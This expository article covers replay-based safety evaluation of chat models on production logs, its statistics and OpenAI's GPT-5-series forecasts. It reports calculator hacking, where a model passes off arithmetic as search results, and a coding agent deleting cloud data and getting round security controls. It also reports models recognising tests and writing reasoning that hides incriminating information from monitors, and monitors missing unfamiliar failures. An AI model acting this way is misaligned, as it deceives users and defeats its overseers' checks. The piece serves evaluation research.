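# The limits of replay-based evaluation on production logs: novel attacks, domain shift and unseen task types

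## How a new model is tested on old conversations

Replay-based evaluation, or replay, tests a new AI model before release by having it answer messages that real users sent to an earlier model. The developer cuts off a stored conversation just after a user message, discards the old model's answer and has the new model write one instead. Repeating this over hundreds of thousands of conversations gives an estimate of how often the new model will misbehave in ordinary use. The developer may also notice kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

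The tests use production logs, which are stored records of real users' conversations with a model already in use. Developers keep these logs private, but WildChat, a public collection, gives some idea of their contents. Its makers gathered a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free use of two OpenAI chat models to people who agreed to have their de-identified transcripts released. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, drew roughly 100,000 of these conversations at random. About two thirds had no more than two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single message in which the user said hello.

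Developers test a new model before release because it can have faults that its predecessor lacked, and a fault in a released model reaches users immediately. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) distinguishes between testing how well a model handles rare situations and finding out which undesired behaviours will appear in ordinary use, and how often.

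Handwritten tests are much better for stress-testing a model than for measuring how often it fails in everyday use. People can only write tests for failures they have thought of, and the prompts over-represent whatever the writers had in mind. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, perhaps from an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file named solution.py, and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

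A test set drawn from real conversations is still biased if the developer picks out the difficult prompts. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, for example, consists of user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, a ChatGPT model from March 2026, gave unsafe replies to 21% of the harassment prompts in this set. In ordinary traffic, about 63 in every 100,000 of its replies were unsafe in that category. Both figures can be correct, but a developer needs the traffic figure to know how often users will run into the problem.

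Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model fail. A red-teamer who gets a refusal rewords the request, wraps it in a story, or splits it into harmless-looking parts and tries again. One success proves that the failure is possible but not how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the inputs reflect the searcher's persistence rather than users' habits. Replay can estimate that rate because its inputs aren't chosen for their difficulty, but nobody in a replay is trying to make the new model fail. OpenAI presents replay as a complement to red-teaming and still runs stress tests. It compared GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, with the model before it on challenging requests from production and on adversarial human red-teaming.

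### Deployment simulation in five steps

OpenAI calls its form of replay deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues applied it to the GPT-5 series of "Thinking" models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In an invented example, a user asks the deployed model how to tile a kitchen floor and gets some general advice. The user then asks for the total cost, explaining that the floor measures 4.2 by 3.5 metres, the tiles cost £32 a square metre, and 10% extra should cover breakages. The deployed model calculates £517.44, and the user then asks about grout.

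The developer first samples user messages uniformly from recent traffic, so every eligible message has the same chance of selection. Suppose the sample includes the question about cost. The developer keeps the conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix, and removes everything after it. Uniform sampling represents each kind of conversation in proportion to how often it occurs, except that long conversations count for more because they contain more user messages. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, and they excluded temporary chats, employee traffic, enterprise accounts and API traffic. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with file attachments, so this conversation would have been ineligible if the user had uploaded a photograph of the kitchen.

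Next the candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes a single reply to the prefix in an environment as close as possible to the live product, including tools such as a web browser. The old message about grout can't be used to continue the conversation, because the user wrote it in response to a different answer. A second model could play the user, but Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. Suppose that the candidate types the multiplication into the browser tool and gets £517.44, which is correct, but falsely presents the figure as something it found by searching.

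An automated audit then searches the replies for failures that are not yet on the developer's list. In the invented case, it flags the kitchen reply and others like it, and the developer adds a category to the list. The category is real; Williams and colleagues call it "calculator hacking", and it appeared with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025.

With the list complete, the developer writes a grader for each category and freezes it. A grader is a model with fixed instructions that labels whether each reply shows a given failure. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade only the last reply in each conversation, across 20 categories ranging from disallowed sexual content to lying about the output of tools. The forecast failure rate is the number of flagged replies divided by the total number of replies. If the grader flags 40 out of 200,000 replies for calculator hacking, the forecast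 is 20 per 100,000. When a category has no flagged replies, Williams and colleagues add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total so that the forecast isn't exactly zero. For 200,000 replies, this gives 0.25 per 100,000.

In the last step, after release, the developer samples users' conversations with the new model and runs the same frozen graders over them. For GPT-5.4, the measurement window ran from 7 to 21 days after launch and included about 700,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues then check whether the list missed any important failures, whether the rate of each known failure rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the real ones. If calculator hacking in the invented example occurs at 30 per 100,000, the forecast had the right direction but was off by a factor of 1.5.

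Freezing the graders keeps the developer from adjusting the measurement until the forecast looks good, but it does not make the graders accurate. A grader that misses one case in three will do so both before and after release, so the forecast rate and the measured rate can match while both are a third too low.

### What the two rates have in common

Williams and colleagues write X → Y when candidate model X answers prefixes of conversations from the deployment of model Y. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 answering messages that users had sent to GPT-5.2. For a given failure, r(X → Y) is its rate in the simulation, which is used to forecast r(X), its rate once X is in use.

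It helps to write both out. Let D_Y(h) be the chance of drawing prefix h from Y's traffic, D_X(h) the chance of drawing it from X's traffic after release, and p_X(h) the chance that X's reply to h shows the failure. Summing over all possible prefixes gives:

r(X → Y) = Σ D_Y(h) × p_X(h)

r(X) = Σ D_X(h) × p_X(h)

The candidate's behaviour, p_X, is the same in both lines as long as the simulated environment matches the live one. The input distribution, D, differs because it describes how often each kind of conversation occurs in a given period or product. The forecast can therefore be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live one or because users bring different conversations to the new model. After release, the developer can separate these errors by running X on prefixes from X's own users, which gives r(X → X). The gap between r(X → X) and r(X) comes from the environment,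 and the gap between r(X → Y) and r(X → X) comes from the prefixes.

The support of an input distribution is the set of inputs with a non-zero probability under it. If an input h is outside the support of D_Y, then D_Y(h) is zero. The product D_Y(h) × p_X(h) is therefore also zero, so h adds nothing to the forecast even if X fails on it every time.

### Where replay comes from

The method is older than chatbots. A recommender system chooses which article or product to show each visitor to a website, and its operator wants to know how a new selection rule would perform without trying it on live visitors. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, developed a way to do this for the front page of Yahoo!, building on a sketch in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010).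 For each visit, their log recorded some facts about the visitor, the article on display, and whether the visitor clicked on it. The log didn't show how the same visitor would have responded to any other article, so they went through it visit by visit and checked which article the new rule would have picked. If the pick matched the article on display, they counted the visit, whether or not the visitor had clicked. Otherwise they dropped it.

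The procedure gives a fair estimate because Yahoo! picked the articles for this part of its traffic at random. Each of the K available articles had a one-in-K chance of being shown, whoever the visitor was, so the visits where the new rule's choice matches the log are a fair sample of all visits. If Yahoo! had shown football stories only to visitors it took for football fans, a new rule that showed football to everybody would have matched the log only on visits by fans, who click on those stories, and would have looked far better than it was. Replay with random display discards most of the log. Li and colleagues had about 40 million logged events and about 20 articles on offer at any moment, so roughly 2 million events were usable for any one rule. On each day of a ten-day test, the click rate from replay came very close to the rate that the same rule achieved on live traffic.

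In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) used their work on the advertisements beside Bing's search results to ask a general question about how a system would have performed over the period of the log if model M* had replaced model M. Williams and colleagues cite this work as the precedent for their own. Bottou and colleagues showed that simply rerunning the data answers the question when the analyst knows every step between the model that changes and the quantity of interest. For example, an analyst can test a new image classifier by running it on the stored pictures and comparing its output with the stored labels. Rerunning the data is not enough for advertising, because a person decides whether to click and nobody knows exactly how that decision is made.

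Randomness in the log also made up for the missing knowledge at Bing. Over five weeks and 22 million result pages, Bing applied a random multiplier to the thresholds an advertisement must clear to win a prominent position. Bottou and colleagues could then estimate the effect of a different setting by giving more weight to the pages it would have made more likely. Their estimates agreed closely with a live trial in which the thresholds were about 18% lower. But the uncertainty grew sharply for settings outside the range of the random multiplier. If the old system rarely took an action, the estimate depends on a handful of pages, and if it never took that action, there are no pages to reweight.

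Replaying conversations is more like the image classifier example than the advertising one. The grader judges the reply itself, so the measurement does not depend on how the user would have reacted, and the developer can generate X's reply to any stored prefix whether or not Y ever wrote anything similar. Deployment simulation therefore does not need random logging. Tools are an exception, since the developer has to reconstruct what a live website or a user's files would have returned. Coverage is still necessary, but it now has to come from the prefixes. Bottou and colleagues ask what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", and r(X → Y) depends on the same assumption, that people would have typed the same things to X as they typed to Y.

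### Three ways a failure can be missing from past data

A developer who searches the old conversations and finds no instance of some failure may be in any of three quite different positions.

A new model can respond to a familiar input in a new way. People were asking ChatGPT to do sums well before GPT-5.1, but no earlier model had answered them with calculator hacking, so reading the old replies would never have revealed it. Replay can reveal it because it takes only the question from the log and gets the answer from the candidate model. In the notation above, D_Y(h) is large and p_X(h) has risen from zero.

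The input that triggers a failure may also be rare. For example, a candidate model might recommend a dangerous dose when someone asks in Faroese about a particular pair of medicines. People occasionally ask such questions, so the input lies within the support, but a random sample may well not include one. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million will probably miss. A larger sample would help, as would sampling riskier conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimates for the oversampling.

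The input may also never have occurred in the log. If the candidate is the first model able to move money between a user's bank accounts, the log contains no half-finished transfers or account permissions, because users could not give the earlier model that task. The log also cannot contain a method of getting round a model's refusals that somebody invents a month after release. In both cases D_Y(h) is zero, and replaying every conversation in the log would not change the estimate. Williams and colleagues accept that even weighted sampling would be insufficient for dangers that come with a model's new abilities and that old prefixes do not sufficiently elicit.

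In a replay run, the grader reports no hits for either the Faroese question or the bank transfer, so the two cases look the same in the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a general warning about its alignment tests that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In replay, the developer also cannot tell from a count of zero what to do next. If the dangerous input is rare, they need to draw more prefixes from the log, but if it has never occurred, they have to get it from somewhere else.

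## What replay has found and how well it has forecast

Most of the evidence on how well replay works comes from OpenAI's own tests on the GPT-5 series. Williams and colleagues used about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They forecast each new model's behavior from its predecessor's traffic. Three changes of model and 20 categories of failure gave them 60 forecasts to compare with real rates. Eleven of the categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work that isn't done.

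The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, since both models were already in use. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, which changed the numbers, and on 20 April they registered a new set, which the main results use. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until 21 April, so they could not have fitted the April forecasts to those outcomes. But the results come from a version of the simulation that did not exist when OpenAI decided to release the model. In its summary of the study, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered and does not mention the change.

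### Whether a failure becomes more or less common

Before a release, a developer first wants to know which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared how well replay and the deliberately difficult Challenging Prompts predict this. Challenging Prompts cover only nine categories of disallowed content, so the three changes of model give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

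For help with violent wrongdoing, the replay and Challenging Prompts results moved in opposite directions. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the rate in real traffic fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies, and the rate in replay fell from 26.2 to 15.9. On the Challenging Prompts, the share of unsafe answers rose slightly, from 2.1% to 2.9%. A few hard prompts can shift a test score like this even if users rarely type anything similar.

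The score of 12 against 7 depends heavily on extremism, which accounts for three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism test prompts, so the tests predicted no change, and Williams and colleagues counted that as wrong each time. Without extremism, replay leads by 9 out of 10 to 7 out of 10. Real extremism failures are also rare, never above 5 per 100,000 replies, so their measured rates are based on small counts. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and replay got all four right. Replay's one miss was sexual content in the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

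### How close the forecast rates came

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three model changes. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Rates can correlate strongly without any forecasting, because some failures are consistently more common than others across models. The published rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for example, correlate at about 0.87 on the same scale.

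Williams and colleagues therefore set replay's GPT-5.4 forecasts against two rivals. One simply assumed that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had. The other converted Challenging Prompts scores into traffic rates by fitting a line, separately for each category, to the results of the three earlier models. They scored every forecast by how probable it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is p, and K of N sampled replies show the failure, the score is:

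−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. The test statistic is replay's score minus the rival's, averaged across categories. The p-value is the share of all possible combinations of sign reversals of these differences that give an average at least as favourable to replay as the actual average.

Replay's forecasts were not significantly better than assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. An earlier version of this analysis gave p = 0.20 because someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse than it was.

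Replay did better against the converted test scores, forecasting more accurately in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had given no unsafe answers to the test prompts, and the converted estimate was 0.7 per 100,000. Replay forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. But Williams and colleagues do not treat the overall result as confirmatory. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error in the converted estimates, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. The converted scores were also a fairly weak baseline, since each line used for the conversion was based on only three models.

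The table gives six of the 20 categories, all in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

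The old rate is harder to improve on when little has changed, partly because it comes from live traffic and so contains no simulation error. If the real rate changes by a factor c, repeating the old rate is wrong by c. If flaws in the simulation make replay miss the new rate by a factor b, replay comes closer only when b is smaller than c. Harassment rose by a factor of 1.13, but replay missed the new rate by a factor of 1.74. Lying about tools rose by a factor of 3.2, and replay was only 4% off. Replay was closer in three of the nine categories that changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and in eight of the eleven that changed more.

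The overall test also gives common failures more weight. Its formula multiplies log p by K, so missing by a given factor counts about ten times as much for a failure that is ten times as common. Replay's loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled its large gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The measurement of fabricated facts is doubtful, because the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, suggests that stripping personal details from conversations may cause false alarms in this category.

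Forecasts have a better record on large changes, but a developer cannot use this directly, because nobody knows before release which changes will be large. The developer can see how far each forecast is from the previous model's rate. For GPT-5.4, eight of the 20 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of 1.5 or more. Five of those eight rates then moved in the forecast direction, and the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) moved in the opposite direction.

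Comparing two simulated rates removes some of this error. The simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was also far too low, at 37.6 per 100,000 compared with a real rate of 56.0. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, which is almost no change from the simulated 37.6. That is much closer to the truth than the fall of a third implied by comparing 36.5 with the real 56.0. This method only works if the simulation is wrong by about the same factor for both models.

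### Forecasts published with later models

OpenAI has published replay forecasts in its system cards since March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The actual rate was 63.4 per 100,000, so for harassment this first forecast was closer than the revised one of 36.5.

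For GPT-5.5, released in April, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000. It called the method experimental and warned that some of its estimates had significant biases. By July, the company had changed the simulation so much that it could not meaningfully compare these forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It said it would prioritize such checks in future.

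The July card also contains a forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. Most of the drop from 56 must come from changes in the measurement, because the harassment rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not differ significantly when OpenAI ran both through the new simulation. A developer who wants to score a forecast has to keep the old graders and simulation running until the outcome is known.

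In July, OpenAI could check only the simulation itself. It had GPT-5.5 respond to prefixes from real GPT-5.5 conversations and compared the results with what the model had actually done in those conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This is an easier test than forecasting, because the simulated and real responses involve the same users and conversations.

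OpenAI forecast mostly small changes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It expected about as much disallowed content overall as from GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It also expected false claims of finished work to fall by about 30%. It used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing many categories at once. With 20 categories, about two changes would be expected to appear significant by chance.

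OpenAI was able to compare one forecast from this period with real use. It simulated its own staff using GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself. The simulation showed more serious overreach than with GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without asking or getting round security controls. When OpenAI monitored real use inside the company, it saw increases of similar size. But some of the prefixes came from staff who were already using an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation matched later use better than it would have with GPT-5.5's traffic alone.

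### Calculator hacking

The evidence that replay can find new kinds of failure, as well as forecast known ones, comes from a single case. In this case, called calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 did sums in the browser tool and passed them off as searches. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning credit in training in a way the developers did not intend. It was the most common misaligned behaviour that OpenAI tracked in GPT-5.1.

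GPT-5's old replies contained no examples of the behaviour. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit of GPT-5.1's simulated replies would have revealed it before release.

They ran this check after they already knew there was something to find. They call the result limited evidence because it concerns one behaviour that was fairly common. That behaviour was also the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic across the four models, so the audit could not be tested on a second case.

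By the time of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking had its own grader, and the task was only to forecast its rate. GPT-5.2 had done it 11.0 times per 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 and the real rate was 35.2, an underestimate by a factor of 21 and the largest error for that model. A developer relying on the forecast would have believed that the problem had almost gone away when it had tripled. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of 3.2.

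Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and live environments, which is plausible because the behaviour involves misusing a tool. They say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form, and that they have since fixed the suspected fault. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the July simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. That may well reflect a real improvement, but a low count for this failure has been badly misleading once before.

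### Failures that no grader looks for

Calculator hacking also shows that finding a new failure depends on the audit, not just on generating the replies. A harassment grader will correctly score a reply containing calculator hacking as free of harassment. If no other grader covers the behaviour, the reply passes as harmless and the developer learns nothing from it.

Williams and colleagues also audited GPT-5.4's real conversations after release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They conclude that no new kind exceeded a preset rate of about 3 per 100,000. This conclusion depends on the audit detecting every new kind of failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample, but they did not measure whether it does.

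OpenAI came closer to measuring this for coding agents used inside the company. A monitoring model reads each piece of work, with instructions that describe the known kinds of misbehaviour, and rates the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated level 3, the monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time.

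OpenAI then simulated an unknown failure by removing almost everything about a known kind from the monitor's instructions and running the monitor again on examples of that kind. The monitor still detected a problem in nearly all the level 3 cases, rating 95% of them as level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half as level 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases at levels 3 and 4, so more than half of these unfamiliar cases would be unlikely to reach a person. OpenAI said it was working on further checks to bring unusual lower-level cases to people's attention.

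Researchers can use users' reactions to search for failures without specifying them in advance. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, assess whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it, and group the problems they found. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

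In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but it was unclear whether they meant cells or whole rows. ChatGPT chose whole rows and supplied no backup, and the user later said that all their data was gone. In another case, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by offering to do the obvious next step instead of doing it. No single message was much of a problem, but the user eventually told it to stop.

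Developers can't apply this method directly to replay as OpenAI runs it, because no user has read the candidate's reply and there is no reaction to examine. The Excel macro might look sensible until someone runs it, and a candidate that writes only one message per conversation can't make eight needless offers in a row. A developer can instead study reactions to the model already in use, turn the problems into new categories, and have graders look for them in the next replay. That helps with failures the old model already has, but if a failure first appears in the candidate, graders still have to notice it from the reply alone.

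How well the search works also depends on the model doing it. On a test set with known answers, Sheahan found that GPT-5 caught more real problems and raised fewer false alarms than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and that o3 did better than the older o1. She suggests that o1, then about a year old, was not good enough for this work. If an audit found no problems, that would therefore have been weaker evidence in 2024 than in 2026, even on identical conversations.

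Another weakness of graders for dishonest behaviour is that they rely on the candidate's written reasoning. To label a statement as a fabricated fact, for example, the grader looks for signs in the reasoning that the model knew it was false. If the reasoning reveals less, the same dishonesty produces fewer flags. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. Astra did better than Sol on several other alignment tests too, so better behaviour probably explains at least part of the fall, but the flag count cannot show how much of it comes from reasoning that reveals less.

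### Whether the conversations look like tests

Even a perfect grader would give the wrong rate if the candidate behaved better in the simulation than it does with users. Williams and colleagues examined this with GPT-5.2 in live ChatGPT conversations, replays of its own users' conversations, and six groups of conventional tests, which ranged from programming problems and competition mathematics to scenarios designed to elicit scheming.

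They then gave each complete conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or a test. The model classified 5.4% of the live conversations as tests. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for the replayed ones. For the conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, whatever the subject. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

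Williams and colleagues also counted how often GPT-5.2, in the reasoning it wrote while answering, considered how it was being overseen, which they call "metagaming". This happened in 0.12% of live conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of test conversations, depending on the type of test. In the same reasoning, they counted explicit remarks that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would misbehave. The rate was 0.018% in live conversations and 1.2% to 26.8% in real alignment tests. On all three measures, the figure for replay was within a factor of 2.6 of the figure for live traffic.

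The close match is partly a result of how replay works. A replayed conversation opens with a real person's messages, so most of what the judge reads is the same kind of material as in live traffic. The comparison also shows that regenerating the last reply does not add an obvious sign of a test. This is an advantage over the conventional tests, which the judge recognised almost every time.

An average over all conversations could still hide a difference in the few conversations that matter most. A model might treat nearly every replayed chat as genuine and still become suspicious when a tool returns an odd result during a risky task. Imitating tools convincingly is much harder than reusing chat messages, and these measurements come from ordinary ChatGPT traffic. They also come from replaying a model on its own users' conversations, whereas a candidate model continues conversations that a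 different model began.

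## How rare a failure can be before replay misses it

A replay can miss a failure because the sample is too small, even if the simulation is perfectly realistic and the grader makes no mistakes. The earlier Faroese question about two medicines is an example.

Suppose that a failure has probability p of appearing in any one replayed reply. If the developer draws n replies independently, the chance that none of them contains it is:

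(1 − p)^n

For the catastrophic failure that Williams and colleagues describe, p is one in 10 million and n is a million. The expected number of cases is 0.1, so the developer has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one. To raise that chance to 95%, they would need about 30 million replays.

### What a count of zero rules out

In practice the developer knows the count and wants to find p. After a clean run, they can ask how large p could be without making such a run very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So:

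p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

A million replays without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 per million. If the released model answered a billion messages a day, that rate would produce about 3,000 failures a day. The true number could also be zero, and the replay can't distinguish between the two. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment because people use these models so much.

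The upper bound can be well above the published forecast. When none of 200,000 replies contains a failure, Williams and colleagues' adjustment for zero counts gives a forecast of 0.25 failures per 100,000 replies. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 per 100,000, six times as high. A developer worried about severe harm needs to know the bound as well as the forecast.

The 3/n upper bound on the failure rate is also too low if the grader misses failures. If it catches only half of them, the bound rises to 6/n, or 6 per million after a million replies with no failures found. The bound also assumes that replies are independent, which replies to the same user are not. A thousand messages from one person about one spreadsheet cover far fewer situations than a thousand messages from different people.

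### The threshold for new kinds of failure

The rule of three suits a failure that already has its own grader. New kinds of failure are harder to find because an auditor may not recognise a single odd reply as the start of a pattern. Williams and colleagues set the limit for their audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations at about 3 per 100,000, the lowest rate at which a new kind of failure would almost certainly appear at least ten times.

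They allowed a 5% chance of error overall and assumed that there were at most ten new kinds. Dividing the 5% equally leaves 0.5% for each kind, which keeps the chance of missing any of them to at most 5%. The detectable rate θ is the lowest rate that satisfies:

P(fewer than 10 cases in N conversations) ≤ 0.05/10

If the expected count is ten, the actual count will fall below ten almost half the time. The expected count has to be about 20 before that chance drops to 0.5%. With N at about 700,000, θ is then 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

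Several rarer kinds of failure could therefore have escaped the audit. Extremism failures in GPT-5.2 occurred at about 0.8 per 100,000. A new kind of failure at that rate would appear about six times in 700,000 conversations, too few to count as detectable. Ten undiscovered kinds, each just below the threshold, would have a combined rate of almost 29 per 100,000, not far below the actual rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

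The threshold also assumes that the audit catches every kind of failure that appears ten times. If a kind had to appear 50 times before the audit caught it, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 10 per 100,000.

The 700,000 conversations date from after GPT-5.4's release, and a replay run before release may use fewer. With 200,000 replays and the same assumptions, the threshold for detecting a new kind of failure is again about 10 per 100,000.

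OpenAI gives a much lower limit in its summary of the study, saying that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages (0.5 per 100,000). OpenAI does not derive the figure, but at that rate 200,000 replays would contain one case on average. The developer would still have a 37% chance of seeing no cases. If they saw exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1 in 8 million to 1 in 36,000. A known failure therefore starts to appear at roughly this lower limit, but an audit should find an unknown one at the higher detectable rate.

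### Replaying more of the risky conversations

Replaying more conversations can catch rarer failures. OpenAI considers this an advantage of the method, since improving coverage takes more computing rather than more people writing tests. But the computing needed rises in proportion to the rarity of the failure, and most of the extra replays are of conversations where nothing was likely to go wrong.

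With stratified sampling, the developer first divides the log into groups, or strata, and then replays more from the risky ones. If stratum k makes up a share w_k of the traffic and has failure rate r_k, the overall rate is:

r = Σ w_k × r_k

Suppose that 0.1% of messages ask about doses of medicine, and that the one-in-10-million failure occurs only in replies to these. Among those replies, its rate is 1 in 10,000. A developer who runs 1 million replays and draws half of them from these messages can expect to see 50 cases, compared with 0.1 in a uniform sample of 1 million. Multiplying the observed rate of 50/500,000 by these messages' 0.1% share of traffic gives the correct overall rate of one in 10 million.

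Importance sampling is the more general version, in which every prefix can have its own chance of selection. Suppose that the developer draws prefix h with probability q(h) instead of its natural probability D_Y(h). They then multiply each result by D_Y(h)/q(h) to undo the distortion:

r(X → Y) ≈ (1/n) × Σ [D_Y(h_i) / q(h_i)] × f_i

Here f_i is 1 if the reply to the i-th prefix shows the failure and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, dose questions make up 0.1% of traffic but half of the sample, so each failure among them has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. A failure anywhere else has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2.

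The method therefore works well only if the developer has guessed correctly where the failures are. If they are in another stratum, moving half the budget to dose questions halves the chance of finding them. A single failure found outside the risky stratum would also raise the estimate by about 2 per million, which is 20 times the overall rate the developer was trying to measure.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a way to learn q from results instead of guessing it. The method tests the model on a small number of inputs, shifts the sampling towards regions where it fails, and repeats this before reweighting as above. On benchmarks, it found failure rates that differed by up to a factor of 2.4 between models that were all more than 99.9% accurate. But the search can concentrate on the right region only after it finds some failures, or at least something that points towards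 them.

False alarms matter more as real failures get rarer. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000. The 500,000 ordinary replays in the example would produce about five false alarms, each with a weight of about 2. The estimated failure rate would be 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times too high. Running more replays would not help, because the false alarms would increase too. The developer could have people check every flagged reply, or measure the grader's errors and correct for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a correction that allows the grader's rates of missed cases and false alarms to differ between strata.

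### Making rare replies more common

A failure can also be rare because the model seldom gives the bad reply, even to the prompt that triggers it. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and instructions for a crime the next time. Replay generates one reply per prefix, so it would usually produce the refusal.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking only one reply per request can miss many failures. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For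 Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Ten thousand replies per prompt would be far too expensive for a large replay. Angell and colleagues therefore apply importance sampling to the replies. They create an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations to make refusals less likely, and then generate replies with that version. For a prompt c, the estimated probability of harm is:

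(1/k) × Σ [p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c)] × h_i

Here p is the probability that the real model would write reply x_i, q is the probability that the unsafe version would write it, and h_i is 1 if a grader calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply once in a million attempts and the unsafe version gives the same reply once in a hundred. In 500 attempts, the unsafe version produces about five such replies. Each has a weight p/q of 1 in 10,000, so the estimate is about one in a million.

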